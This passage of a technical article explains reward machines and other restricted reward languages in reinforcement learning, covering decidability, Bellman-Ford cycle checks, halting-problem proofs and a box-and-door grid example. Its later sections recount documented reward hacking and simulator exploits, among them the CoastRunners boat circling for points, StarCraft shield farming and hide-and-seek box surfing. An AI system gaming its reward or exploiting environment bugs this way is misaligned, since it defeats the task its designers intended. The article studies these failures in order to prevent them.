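# Restricted reward languages in Turing-complete simulators and environments

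## What is a restricted reward language, and what runs beneath it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most people use a general-purpose language such as Python to write the code that assigns those rewards. They could instead use a restricted reward language, a formal language for rewards that is weak enough for an algorithm to answer questions about any program in it. The best-known example is the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that reads a stream of true-or-false facts about the agent's situation and outputs rewards. Before training begins, a computer can check, for instance, whether any sequence of events would make the machine give a reward twice.

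The restriction applies only to the reward. The environment beneath it may be a physics engine, a video game, an operating system or part of the physical world. That environment is still as complex as before, and agents have earned reward by exploiting its complexity.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. At each step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), where p is the transition function. The agent then receives the reward r(s, a, s′), a single number. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks each action in each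 state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward that arrives k moves after the first is multiplied by γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the sixth move adds only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to that sum, so the agent does better by reaching the same reward sooner.

In this notation r and p take the same arguments, but they are very different in practice. In a simulator, p is the code that moves bodies, resolves collisions and updates memory. The reward r is usually a much shorter function that runs once the new state exists, and a programmer can rewrite either one without changing the other. The difference is greater with a robot, because nobody programs physical effects such as the friction of the floor. Someone must still program the reward function, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, because artificial agents do not perceive reward in their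 surroundings.

### Decidable, Turing-complete, reachable

A question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer. Whether a given sudoku has a solution is decidable because a program can try all of the finitely many ways to fill the blanks. The standard undecidable example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

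A language or system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. A language can meet this standard with few features. In December 2020 Microsoft announced LAMBDA, which lets Excel users define functions in the formula language that can call one another or themselves. This addition made Excel Turing-complete. It also made Excel subject to the halting problem, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every possible spreadsheet of unlimited size, whether its calculation will end.

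Reachability is the question of whether a system can ever get from a starting state to a given state. For example, a sliding puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame. If someone takes the 14 and the 15 out of a solved puzzle and swaps them, no sequence of slides will put the tiles back in order. The puzzle has finitely many positions, so a program can settle any such question by exploring them. No general method exists for Turing-complete systems, because it would also have to decide whether any given program reaches a halted state, which is impossible. Many of the questions a designer has about an agent are reachability questions, such as whether it can ever get the reward without doing the work.

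### The case for weak languages

The argument for choosing a weak language on purpose comes from the design of the Web. In *Principles of Design*, Berners-Lee (1998) compared two ways of publishing the weather. If a page holds the weather as structured data, any program can tabulate, average or plot it. If a Java applet displays the weather, a person has to watch it run to find out what it means. He kept HTML from being a programming language for this reason. The technical architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the Web's standards body, later approved a fuller statement of the idea, *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006). *The Rule of Least Power* advises authors to use the least powerful language suitable for the information, constraint or program at hand. It adds that weaker languages are usually easier to secure, but that a language too weak for its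 job leads to clumsy workarounds. It proposes the rule only for publishing on the Web.

Security researchers arrived at a similar rule by studying attackers. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, December 2011) proposed treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, and the code that handles input as a machine for recognising that language. If recognising the language is undecidable, no general check of validity exists, and testing is unlikely to find all the ways bad input gets through. An attacker can then craft input that drives the software into states its developers never planned for. The crafted input is a program for an unintended computer inside the software, called a weird machine. The researchers' first principle is therefore that computational power is a privilege, and designers should grant whoever sends the input as little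 of it as the task needs. This approach is called language-theoretic security.

Both texts' arguments extend easily to rewards, though neither text is about them. People want to understand a reward program before they run it, because an agent that has trained on a faulty one has already learned the wrong behaviour. Training also resembles an attack on the reward program, because it steers the agent toward whatever the program rewards, including cases the programmer never thought of. Both arguments are therefore reasons to use the weakest language that can still express the task.

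Toro Icarte and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 to help agents learn faster. Most methods treat the reward function as a black box that the agent can only query. They instead showed the agent the structure of the reward, so that it could split a long task into stages. Because reward machines are finite-state, a program can also analyse that structure for errors, though this was not their original purpose.

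### The reward machine, formally

Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, give a compact definition. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δ, R, u₀, uₐ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states, with a starting state u₀ and an accepting state uₐ that stands for success;
- P is a finite set of propositions, statements about the environment that are true or false at any moment;
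- δ: U × 2ᴾ → U is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true at that moment, and returns the next machine state (2ᴾ means the set of all subsets of P);
- R: U × U → ℝ is the reward function, which attaches a number to each move from one machine state to another.

A label is the set of propositions true at one moment. The labelling function, which Toro Icarte and colleagues write as L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ, takes the environment's old state, the action and the new state, and returns a label. If the machine is in state u and receives a label ℓ, it moves to u′ = δ(u, ℓ) and outputs the reward R(u, u′). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as transducing a sequence of labels ℓ₁ℓ₂…ℓₖ into a sequence of rewards r₁r₂…rₖ over a whole run. An ordinary reward machine is deterministic, so the same sequence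 of labels always produces the same sequence of rewards.

The machine states serve as memory. In the field's standard example, an agent on a grid must fetch coffee and then take it to an office, and the environment's state is only the agent's position. The agent should be rewarded for being in the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, which cannot be determined from its position alone. Two working states are enough to record this, one for before the agent gets coffee and one for after.

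Having a finite number of states also limits what a reward machine can express. Reward machines have the power of regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Sassaman and colleagues place the corresponding class, the regular languages, at the weakest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the computing power needed to recognise them. A reward machine cannot make reward depend on an unlimited count of visits to a room. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that it also cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, which linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements about "always" and "eventually") can.

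How restricted the language is depends on the variant. In the general definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state returns a reward function over environment states and actions, so a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the latest step. If that function is arbitrary Python code, the finite-state machine around it guarantees very little. Only their "simple reward machine", which returns a number for each label, is restricted in every part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) make a related complaint about an earlier design by Zhou and Li, in which conditions and rewards may be any function of the entire history. They observe that functions this expressive would, in theory, make the machine unnecessary.

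### A box, a mark and a door

In a toy task that illustrates the parts, an agent on a 6 by 6 grid must push a box onto a mark on the floor and then reach a door. Coordinates give the column and then the row, counting from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1, 2) and the box at (3, 2); the mark is at (5, 2) and the door at (6, 3). The actions are up, down, left and right. When the agent walks into the box, both move one cell in that direction if the grid has a cell beyond the box; otherwise neither moves. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

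The reward machine uses two propositions: *mark*, true when the box is on the mark, and *door*, true when the agent is at the door. It has three states. In u₀, the box has not yet reached the mark. The machine moves to u₁ on the first label that contains *mark*, and from u₁ to the accepting state u₂ on the next label that contains *door*. On any other label it stays in its current state, and no transition leaves u₂. The reward R(u₁, u₂) is 1 and every other reward is 0, so the agent receives a reward only once, on completion. Two propositions give four possible labels, so with three states the full transition table has twelve entries.

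One run goes as follows.

| Move | Agent | Box | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | – | u₀ | – |
| 1, right | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| 2, right | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| 3, right | (4, 2) | (5, 2) | {*mark*} | u₁ | 0 |
| 4, up | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | {*mark*} | u₁ | 0 |
| 5, right | (5, 3) | (5, 2) | {*mark*} | u₁ | 0 |
| 6, right | (6, 3) | (5, 2) | {*mark*, *door*} | u₂ | 1 |

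On move 3, the agent is at (3, 2) and chooses "right". The box is in the way at (4, 2), so the grid code slides it to (5, 2) and puts the agent at (4, 2). The labelling function compares the positions of the box and the mark and, since they are equal, emits {*mark*}. The machine looks up δ(u₀, {*mark*}), which is u₁, and returns the reward R(u₀, u₁), which is 0. The agent chooses its next move only after these steps.

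The twelve entries contain a flaw. Once the machine is in u₁, its transitions no longer depend on the box. If the agent had moved right again on move 4, it would have pushed the box off the mark to (6, 2) and could still have reached the door on move 6 for the same reward. A designer who wants the box on the mark at the end can require both *mark* and *door* for the last transition. Flaws like this in a reward program are easy to find when the language is weak.

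Other facts about the task are not in the machine. Once the box touches an outer wall, it can only slide along that wall, because the agent cannot get behind it to push it back. If this happens before the box has been on the mark, the agent can never get the reward. This follows from the rules for pushing, so one has to examine the grid code to discover it. Here that is trivial, because the agent and box always occupy different cells, which gives 36 × 35 = 1,260 states, and a computer can list them instantly.

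Furelos-Blanco and colleagues make the same division at a larger scale, treating the task (a reward machine) and the level (a grid with rooms, keys and doors) as separate objects and drawing each at random. When they drew the two independently, most pairs were unsolvable. A task can be unsolvable even if it mentions only objects present in the level, for example if the agent cannot reach the key to a locked door. The reward machine alone does not determine whether the task can be solved, and they note that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem while generating it.

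### Three layers

The run above involved three separate pieces of software. The reward program, or reward layer, is the table of twelve entries. The labelling function is the pair of comparisons that produce *mark* and *door*. The environment layer is everything that turns actions into new states, here the rules for walking and pushing. In some implementations the separation is visible in the code. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, wrap an off-the-shelf environment in a monitor that evaluates logical predicates at every step, then wrap the result in the reward machine.

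Because the layers are separate, one can replace the lower two and leave the top one alone.

| Layer | On the grid | In a physics simulator | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward program | twelve entries | the same twelve | the same twelve |
| Labelling function | two comparisons of coordinates | distance thresholds on simulated positions | a camera and an image classifier |
| Environment | pushing rules, 1,260 states | code for contact, friction and motion | a robot, a box and a floor |

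Every guarantee about the twelve entries still holds as we move from left to right, while the rest of the system grows from a page of code to something nobody can write down in full.

The middle layer, the labelling function, gets less attention than it deserves. Krug and Neider complain that the user has to write one by hand for each environment and task, and that it must be generic enough to serve many tasks yet specific enough for the one at hand. Most methods that learn reward machines from experience also assume that the labels are always right. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) call this a key limitation, since sensors and AI models rarely detect events perfectly. Their method keeps a probability for each event instead of true or false, and in their tests it performed about as well as handwritten reward machines.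 This helps with random error, but it gives no assurance about an agent that learns to produce situations where the detector goes wrong.

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines move the boundary by doing without a labelling function. Each transition carries a formula about the environment's state, and the machine takes the transition when the formula holds. In the box-and-door task, the formula "box column = 5 and box row = 2" would replace the proposition *mark*. The formulas must belong to a logic in which a program can decide whether a formula can ever be true and whether it is always true. Krug and Neider use linear arithmetic over the real numbers. A program can then verify, for example, that no state of the environment triggers two conflicting transitions. The definition of "on the mark" is now in the part that a computer can check, but the machine still relies on the environment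 to report the box's column and row.

This arrangement leads to the main objection to restricted reward languages, which is that they make only the first of the three layers checkable. A proof about a reward machine covers sequences of labels, but not which sequences the environment can produce or how. Suppose a bug in the grid code made a box jump to the mark when the agent pressed it twice against a wall. The box would be at the mark, so the labelling function would correctly emit {*mark*}. The machine would move to u₁, as it should, and the agent would walk to the door and collect its reward. Every theorem about the machine would still be true. If a run that used the bug and a run that didn't produced the same labels, the machine would have to give them the same reward. Behaviour that earns reward through something the environment permits but its designers did not intend is called a simulator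 exploit.

A defender of weak reward languages can accept all of this and still want to use them. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their own remedy, writing that a provably correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable", though it greatly reduces what an attacker can reach. The gap in the twelve entries was a real flaw that could be found just by reading them carefully. How useful it is to be able to find flaws this way depends on what share of the important failures are in the reward program rather than below it.

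Language-theoretic security is awkward support for defenders of restricted reward languages, however. Its advice is to examine the code that processes input from an untrusted party. In reinforcement learning that party is the agent, which never sends labels to the reward program but sends actions, which the environment processes first. By that principle, the first place to restrict computational power is the simulator, game or operating system, which a restricted reward language leaves unchanged.

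## What can be proved from the reward program alone?

A reward machine is a finite graph whose nodes are the machine states. Each label gives an arrow from one state to the next, with a reward attached. A computer can answer many questions about a reward machine by exploring this graph, without an agent or an environment. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) lets the reward depend on the current machine state and the label, written σ(u, ℓ). Two labels that lead from one state to the same next state can then give different rewards, which would be impossible if the reward depended only on the two states.

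### Four questions an algorithm can answer

The simplest question is whether any label sequence earns a reward. A program can answer it by starting at u₀ and following every arrow, looking for one that gives a reward. For the box-and-door machine, it reaches u₁ on {*mark*} and finds the reward on {*door*}, so a sequence of two labels is enough.

Two machines are equivalent if they return the same rewards for every label sequence. To check this, the program feeds both machines the same labels, tracks the pair of states they are in, and looks for a reachable pair and a label on which the rewards differ. The original box-and-door machine and the corrected one, whose last transition requires both *mark* and *door*, have three states each, so there are at most nine pairs and four labels to try in each. The two machines are not equivalent, because on the sequence {*mark*}, {*door*} the original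 returns 1 and the corrected one returns 0.

Xu and colleagues give a limit on how long a label sequence needs to be to distinguish two reward machines that differ. They turn a reward machine with n states into a finite automaton with n + 1 states, which reads pairs of labels and rewards and accepts exactly the sequences that the reward machine would produce. If two automata differ, they differ on some sequence no longer than their total number of states minus one. For two three-state reward machines, that is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 labels.

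A program can also work out the most a machine can pay in a given number of steps. Let Wₖ(u) be the largest total reward available from state u in at most k labels. W₀(u) is 0 for every state, and after that

Wₖ(u) = max(0, max over ℓ of [σ(u, ℓ) + Wₖ₋₁(δ(u, ℓ))]),

where the 0 allows for stopping early. For the box-and-door machine the values for (u₀, u₁, u₂) are (0, 1, 0) after one round, (1, 1, 0) after two, and (1, 1, 0) again after three.

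The same calculation detects a positive-reward cycle, which is a sequence of labels that has a positive total reward and returns the machine to the state where the sequence began. If the machine has N states, all reachable, the program computes W up to round N and compares the values from the last two rounds.

- If some value grew in round N, the best route for that value takes N steps and passes through N + 1 states, so at least one state occurs twice. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences leaves a shorter route, which earns at most the value from round N − 1. That value is smaller, so the loop itself must have had a positive total.
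- If no value grew, the next round would start from the same numbers and produce the same numbers, and so would every round after it. A paying cycle would make some value grow forever, so there is none.

This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The box-and-door machine has three states and its values did not change between rounds two and three, so it has no cycle with positive total reward. The running time grows with the number of states and labels. Ten propositions give 1,024 labels and twenty give more than a million, but one logical formula usually covers many labels, so a program can often process them together.

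Xu and colleagues also describe a class of reward machines that need no such check. These machines give a reward of 1 only on entering a state marked as final from a different state, and no final state may lie on a cycle other than a loop to itself. Each final state can therefore give a reward at most once. The box-and-door machine belongs to this class.

Not every system uses exact checks like these. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to write reward machines. A critic reviews the candidate machines, and its prompt includes the instruction "Ensure reward magnitudes do not allow for reward hacking", where reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not want. Such a critic might detect problems that nobody has expressed as a formal question, but it can also miss a cycle with positive total reward, which Bellman–Ford will always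 find.

### Which results hold in every environment

All four checks consider every possible label sequence, including those that no environment would produce. Anything true of all sequences is therefore true of the ones a particular environment produces. In the box-and-door task, the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1 whatever the simulator does, even if a bug makes the box jump to the mark. This bound holds only if the agent cannot trigger the code that returns the machine to u₀. Otherwise, the agent could collect the reward again.

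Results of the opposite kind, which report that some sequence exists, are only warnings.

| Check | Holds in every environment | Depends on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Does any sequence pay? | No sequence pays | Whether a paying sequence can occur |
| Are two machines equivalent? | They always give the same reward | Whether a sequence that separates them can occur |
| What is the most it can pay in n steps? | The total never exceeds this figure | Whether the agent can earn that much |
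| Is there a paying cycle? | Payment cannot go on forever | Whether the agent can go round the cycle |

The sequence {*mark*}, {*door*} that separated the two box-and-door machines shows the difference, because the grid cannot produce it. The agent has to push the box off the mark, which puts the agent on the mark, two moves from the door. However, the grid can produce {*mark*}, { }, { }, {*door*}, and the machines also disagree on that sequence, so the warning was correct here. Xu and colleagues had the opposite result in an experiment with a simulated car. Their algorithm inferred a reward machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence that the simulated streets allowed.

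### CoastRunners

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. Players score points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing its movement to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it still scored 20 percent more than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour.

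A two-state reward machine can model this kind of score. In the state *racing*, each label that contains *target* adds a fixed number of points and keeps the machine in that state. A label that contains *finish* moves it to the state *over*, where no label adds points. The maximum total reward can rise by one target's points with each label, so Bellman–Ford immediately detects a positive-reward cycle. A designer would have had this warning before training began.

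The warning does not show that the agent will go in circles. A boat that races honestly follows the same cycle in the reward machine, once for every target it hits. If the targets never reappeared, it could only follow the cycle as many times as there were targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the game lasts two minutes, an honest race hits 40 targets, and circling in the lagoon hits three targets per lap. If a lap takes ten seconds, the agent hits 36 targets by circling, so it does better by racing. If the targets reappear sooner and a lap takes eight seconds, it hits 45 and does better by circling. The reward machine is identical in both cases, and contains neither the lap time nor the number of targets on the course. Dharna and colleagues also conclude that one cannot analyse the reward function alone. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets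 had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon.

They report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Units of the Protoss race have shields that regenerate, so the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. A reward machine that rewards damage has a cycle that yields reward against any enemy, but if the enemies cannot recover, their total health limits how often the agent can use it. The total reward is unlimited only because the game lets shields regenerate.

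A designer can respond to the warning by removing the cycle. If the course has k targets and the machine rewards each one only in course order, it needs k + 1 states, has no cycle that gives reward and never rewards more than k targets. The boat would then soon stop earning reward by circling in the lagoon. Letting the boat hit the targets in any order takes many more states, because the machine has to track which ones it has already rewarded. With fifteen targets, it needs a state for each of the 32,768 possible subsets.

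### A two-state reward and the halting problem

Whether an agent can use a reward depends on the environment as well as the reward machine, and no algorithm can examine the two together and settle the question for all environments. The proof uses a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters holding whole numbers. Each instruction does one of three things: it adds 1 to a counter and goes to another instruction; it tests a counter, going to one instruction if the counter is zero and otherwise subtracting 1 and going to a different one; or it halts. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that these machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

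Given any two-counter machine M, we can build an environment and a reward machine as follows.

1. The environment's state is (i, c₁, c₂), the number of the current instruction and the values of the two counters. It starts at (1, 0, 0).
2. Whatever action the agent takes, the environment carries out instruction i of M and updates the three numbers.
3. The labelling function emits {*halt*} on the step when M halts and { } on every other step.
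4. The reward machine has two states, v₀ and v₁. It moves from v₀ to v₁ on {*halt*} and pays 1. Everything else pays 0.

The agent can earn the reward if and only if M halts. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for any environment and reward machine, whether the agent can ever earn a reward. We could then find out whether M halts by running the algorithm on this environment. That would solve the halting problem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

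The reward machine in this proof is the same for every M, and it passes every check. Some sequence earns reward, the total never exceeds 1, and no cycle gives reward. The difficulty is all in the environment, so a weaker reward language would not help unless it were too weak to give any reward. For example, M could go through the even numbers above 2 and halt when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether the agent can earn its reward would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

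Running the environment can show that M halts, because the reward eventually arrives, but no amount of waiting can prove that M never halts. Similarly, tests can find an exploit, but in an unrestricted environment no general method can establish that there are none. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all such environments, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular one has no exploits.

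The same difficulty affects many other questions about an environment. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. An environment written in a general-purpose language is a program that takes actions and returns labels. Two such properties of an environment are "some series of actions earns the reward" and "every run that earns the reward puts the box on the mark first".

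Rice's theorem applies directly if the environment's code might run forever within a single step. If every step always finishes, as in the two-counter machine, a program can answer any question about the first n steps of a deterministic environment by trying every sequence of actions. With four actions and 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences. Whether the agent can ever earn the reward, with no limit on time, is still undecidable.

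Rice's theorem also explains why restricted reward languages are attractive. No algorithm can decide for every Python reward function whether it will ever return more than 1. The theorem doesn't apply to reward machines, because they are not Turing-complete.

### Finite environments

If the environment has finitely many states, the question can be answered by a search. Xu and colleagues combine the environment and the reward machine into a product whose states are pairs (s, v), where s is an environment state and v is a machine state. Under action a, the product moves from (s, v) to (s′, v′) with probability p(s, a, s′) if v′ = δ(v, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. Here L gives the label of the environment's step, and δ gives the machine's next state for that label. The reward in the product depends only on the latest step, because the machine state records the relevant history.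 A policy earns the same expected reward in the product as in the original task.

Exploring the product shows whether the agent can ever earn a reward. For the box-and-door task, the product has at most 1,260 × 3 = 3,780 states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines a cycle in the product as a stretch of a run that returns both the environment and the machine to the states they started in. A search of the product for cycles that earn reward finds only those the environment allows. For a finite model of CoastRunners, the product would include the boat's position and the time until each target reappears, and a program could calculate whether circling or finishing earns more reward.

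Two reward machines can be compared inside one environment in the same way, using triples of the environment's state and each machine's state instead of pairs. The original and corrected box-and-door machines give at most 1,260 × 3 × 3 = 11,340 triples. If the machines can disagree on the grid, they can do so within 11,340 steps, because a longer route would repeat a triple and could be shortened. Shehab and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove how long an agent's histories must be for a program to infer a reward machine from them. The bound for the reward machines alone was seven labels, so adding even a tiny grid raises it more than a thousandfold. Each additional bit of memory in an environment doubles the number of states it could be in.

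### When the labels are wrong

The bound on total reward holds even when the labels are wrong, because it covers every label sequence. But if the labels are wrong, the reward no longer shows that the agent has done the task. For example, if a shadow in the camera image is labelled as the box, the box-and-door machine still gives a total reward of at most 1, but the agent may receive it without doing the task.

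Even a good sensor can often be wrong when it reports something rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, with a sensor that is right 99% of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only about 65%. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the 200 from the coffee cells would produce 198 correct detections and the other 10,600 would produce 106 false alarms, so only 198 of the 304 reports of coffee would be correct. False alarms also add up over an episode. If a sensor wrongly reports that the task is complete on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false completion within 100 steps is 63%.

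Parac and colleagues use probabilities to cope with such errors, but their update rule treats every reading as fresh evidence. In one of their examples, the agent stays in the same cell and receives the same reading three times, and the probability that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the repeated readings add no information. Parac and colleagues report little practical effect in their experiments, but in principle an agent whose reward depends on these probabilities could increase its reward by staying wherever the readings are favourable.

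Another experiment used sensors closer to those in a real application, which were classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. Agents given a correct, handwritten reward machine still learned suboptimal policies, and no check of that reward program would have revealed the problem.

### The pull towards stronger reward languages

Reward machines cannot count without limit, which some researchers find too restrictive. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, consider a task in which the agent must observe event A some number of times and then event B the same number of times. Each number would need a separate reward machine. They instead write rewards in the Runtime Monitoring Language, a language for checking running software against a specification, which can store values and use them later. One of their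 specifications lets the agent move north any distance and then requires it to move south the same distance.

Donnelly and colleagues compared rewards written in the Runtime Monitoring Language with counting reward automata, which are reward machines with added counters. In one experiment, an agent on a grid of letters had to read a number N at A, go to B and C, and then observe D N times. The automata they built handled values of N up to 3, an arbitrary limit, and failed above it. With the Runtime Monitoring Language, the agent learned the task for every value they tried, from 1 to 10. Specifications in this language can also be much shorter than standard reward machines. If the right next step depends on whether a count has reached M, a standard reward machine needs more branches as M grows, while the Runtime Monitoring Language specification stays the same size.

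These gains come with weaker guarantees. A reward program that can store any number may have infinitely many states, and standard learning methods that keep a table of values are then not guaranteed to converge. The experiments avoided this problem by using tasks with finitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about their reward programs are decidable.

Counting reward automata are described as Turing-complete once they have two counters. The reward program can then run the two-counter machine from the halting proof in place of the environment, executing one instruction for each label it reads and giving a reward when the machine halts. It is then undecidable whether any label sequence earns a reward, which is the easiest of the four questions. With only one counter, this question would be decidable.

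In many tasks a designer can use counters and still run all four checks. If an episode lasts 500 steps and a counter rises by at most 1 per step, no counter exceeds 500. Two counters then have at most 501 × 501 = 251,001 combinations of values. A program can expand a short specification with counters into an ordinary reward machine, with one state for each combination of counter values and original state, and run the checks on that machine. This does not work if the specification stores arbitrary values, such as distances measured as real numbers.

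### Why restrict the reward anyway

A restricted reward language can rule out some failures. A reward machine with no cycle that gives reward cannot reward an agent endlessly, as CoastRunners did, in any environment. A cap on total reward also limits how much an agent can gain from a bug in the simulator. On the box-and-door grid, with a discount factor of 0.9, the intended six-move solution is worth about 0.59, and a glitch that finished the task in two moves would be worth 0.9. The agent would still prefer the glitch, but it would gain only about 50% more than from the intended solution. If the machine had a cycle that gave reward, the agent's gains would increase with every lap.

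The designer still has to think of the right properties to check. Shehab and colleagues warn that reward machines written by hand are prone to specification errors, and the original box-and-door machine is an example. It has a sequence that produces reward, a reward cap of 1 and no cycle that produces reward, but none of these results reveals its flaw. A designer could find the flaw by checking whether the last label of every sequence that produces reward contains *mark*. A program can do this by inspecting the transitions that give reward.

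Faults are also easier to locate. Suppose an agent earns the reward without doing the task as intended. The record of labels and machine states shows the step on which the machine moved to u₁ because it received {*mark*}. An engineer can replay that step and look at the box. If the box was not on the mark, the labelling function is wrong. If the box was there but had jumped across the grid, the simulator is wrong. If the box arrived properly and all the labels are correct, the reward machine describes the wrong task. When a single Python function reads the simulator's memory and computes the reward directly, the engineer has to separate these possibilities by hand.

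## Which documented exploits came from the simulator?

Dharna and colleagues divide cases of reward hacking into two groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent collects it while playing within the rules, as the CoastRunners boat did. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the agent avoids the task by exploiting a glitch or a missing constraint in the environment. Designers usually correct a flawed reward by changing which behavior it rewards, and a flawed environment by changing its code. The collection has six cases in each group, but the editors chose cases that had surprised researchers, so the even split is weak evidence of how common each kind is.

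Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the constraints of the environment define the task together. A rule that ends an episode early could belong to either. In a common benchmark, a simulated humanoid must walk forward as fast as it can, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed that rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. A programmer could write the height rule into the simulator as a reset, or into a reward machine as a transition to a state that gives no reward.

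Classifying exploits by how they were fixed depends partly on what the researchers found convenient to change. It is more reliable to identify the layer at fault by checking whether the environment behaved as its designers believed, whether the labels were true, and whether the reward program assigned the right reward to true labels.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an area with boxes, ramps and walls, and could grab objects or lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. At each later step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of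 them. The seekers received the opposite.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using a ramp, and within 10 million more the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. By 380 million episodes, however, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing.

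Box surfing was possible because agents move by applying a force to themselves, which works whether or not they are touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so if an agent grabs the box under its feet and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against. Baker and colleagues left the rule in place, and the hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes before building their shelter. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

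The hiders also exploited the physics by pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which could force it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Physics engines commonly let two solid bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a body that gets far enough into a wall can come out on the other side. The technology site Packt Hub reproduced a list of surprises from the project, which includes seekers learning to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

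In early versions of the hide-and-seek environment, the floor had no edge. Hiders picked up a wall or a box and kept running, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, but a Packt Hub list describes it as a rare outcome. The researchers changed the environment by putting walls around the play area, and changed the reward by adding −10 for leaving an 18-metre square.

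The hiders' original reward is easy to write as a reward machine with one state and one proposition, *seen*. Bellman–Ford would immediately report a positive-reward cycle, because every label without *seen* gives a reward of 1. But this cycle is an intended part of the game, and a hider in a shelter follows the same one as a hider that runs away forever. Checking is more useful for the repair. If the program applies the −10 penalty at every step spent outside, a hidden runaway gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than being seen. If it applies the penalty only once, a runaway can still collect up to 144 − 10 = 134 over the 144 scored steps, almost as much as a perfect hider. A computer can find this difference from the reward machine alone, but only after someone thinks to add the proposition *outside*.

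### Errors in the arithmetic

Some exploits come from how a simulator stores and updates numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring candidates in a population and vary them. In one account, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A controller scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little stress on the hook, cable, airframe and pilot.

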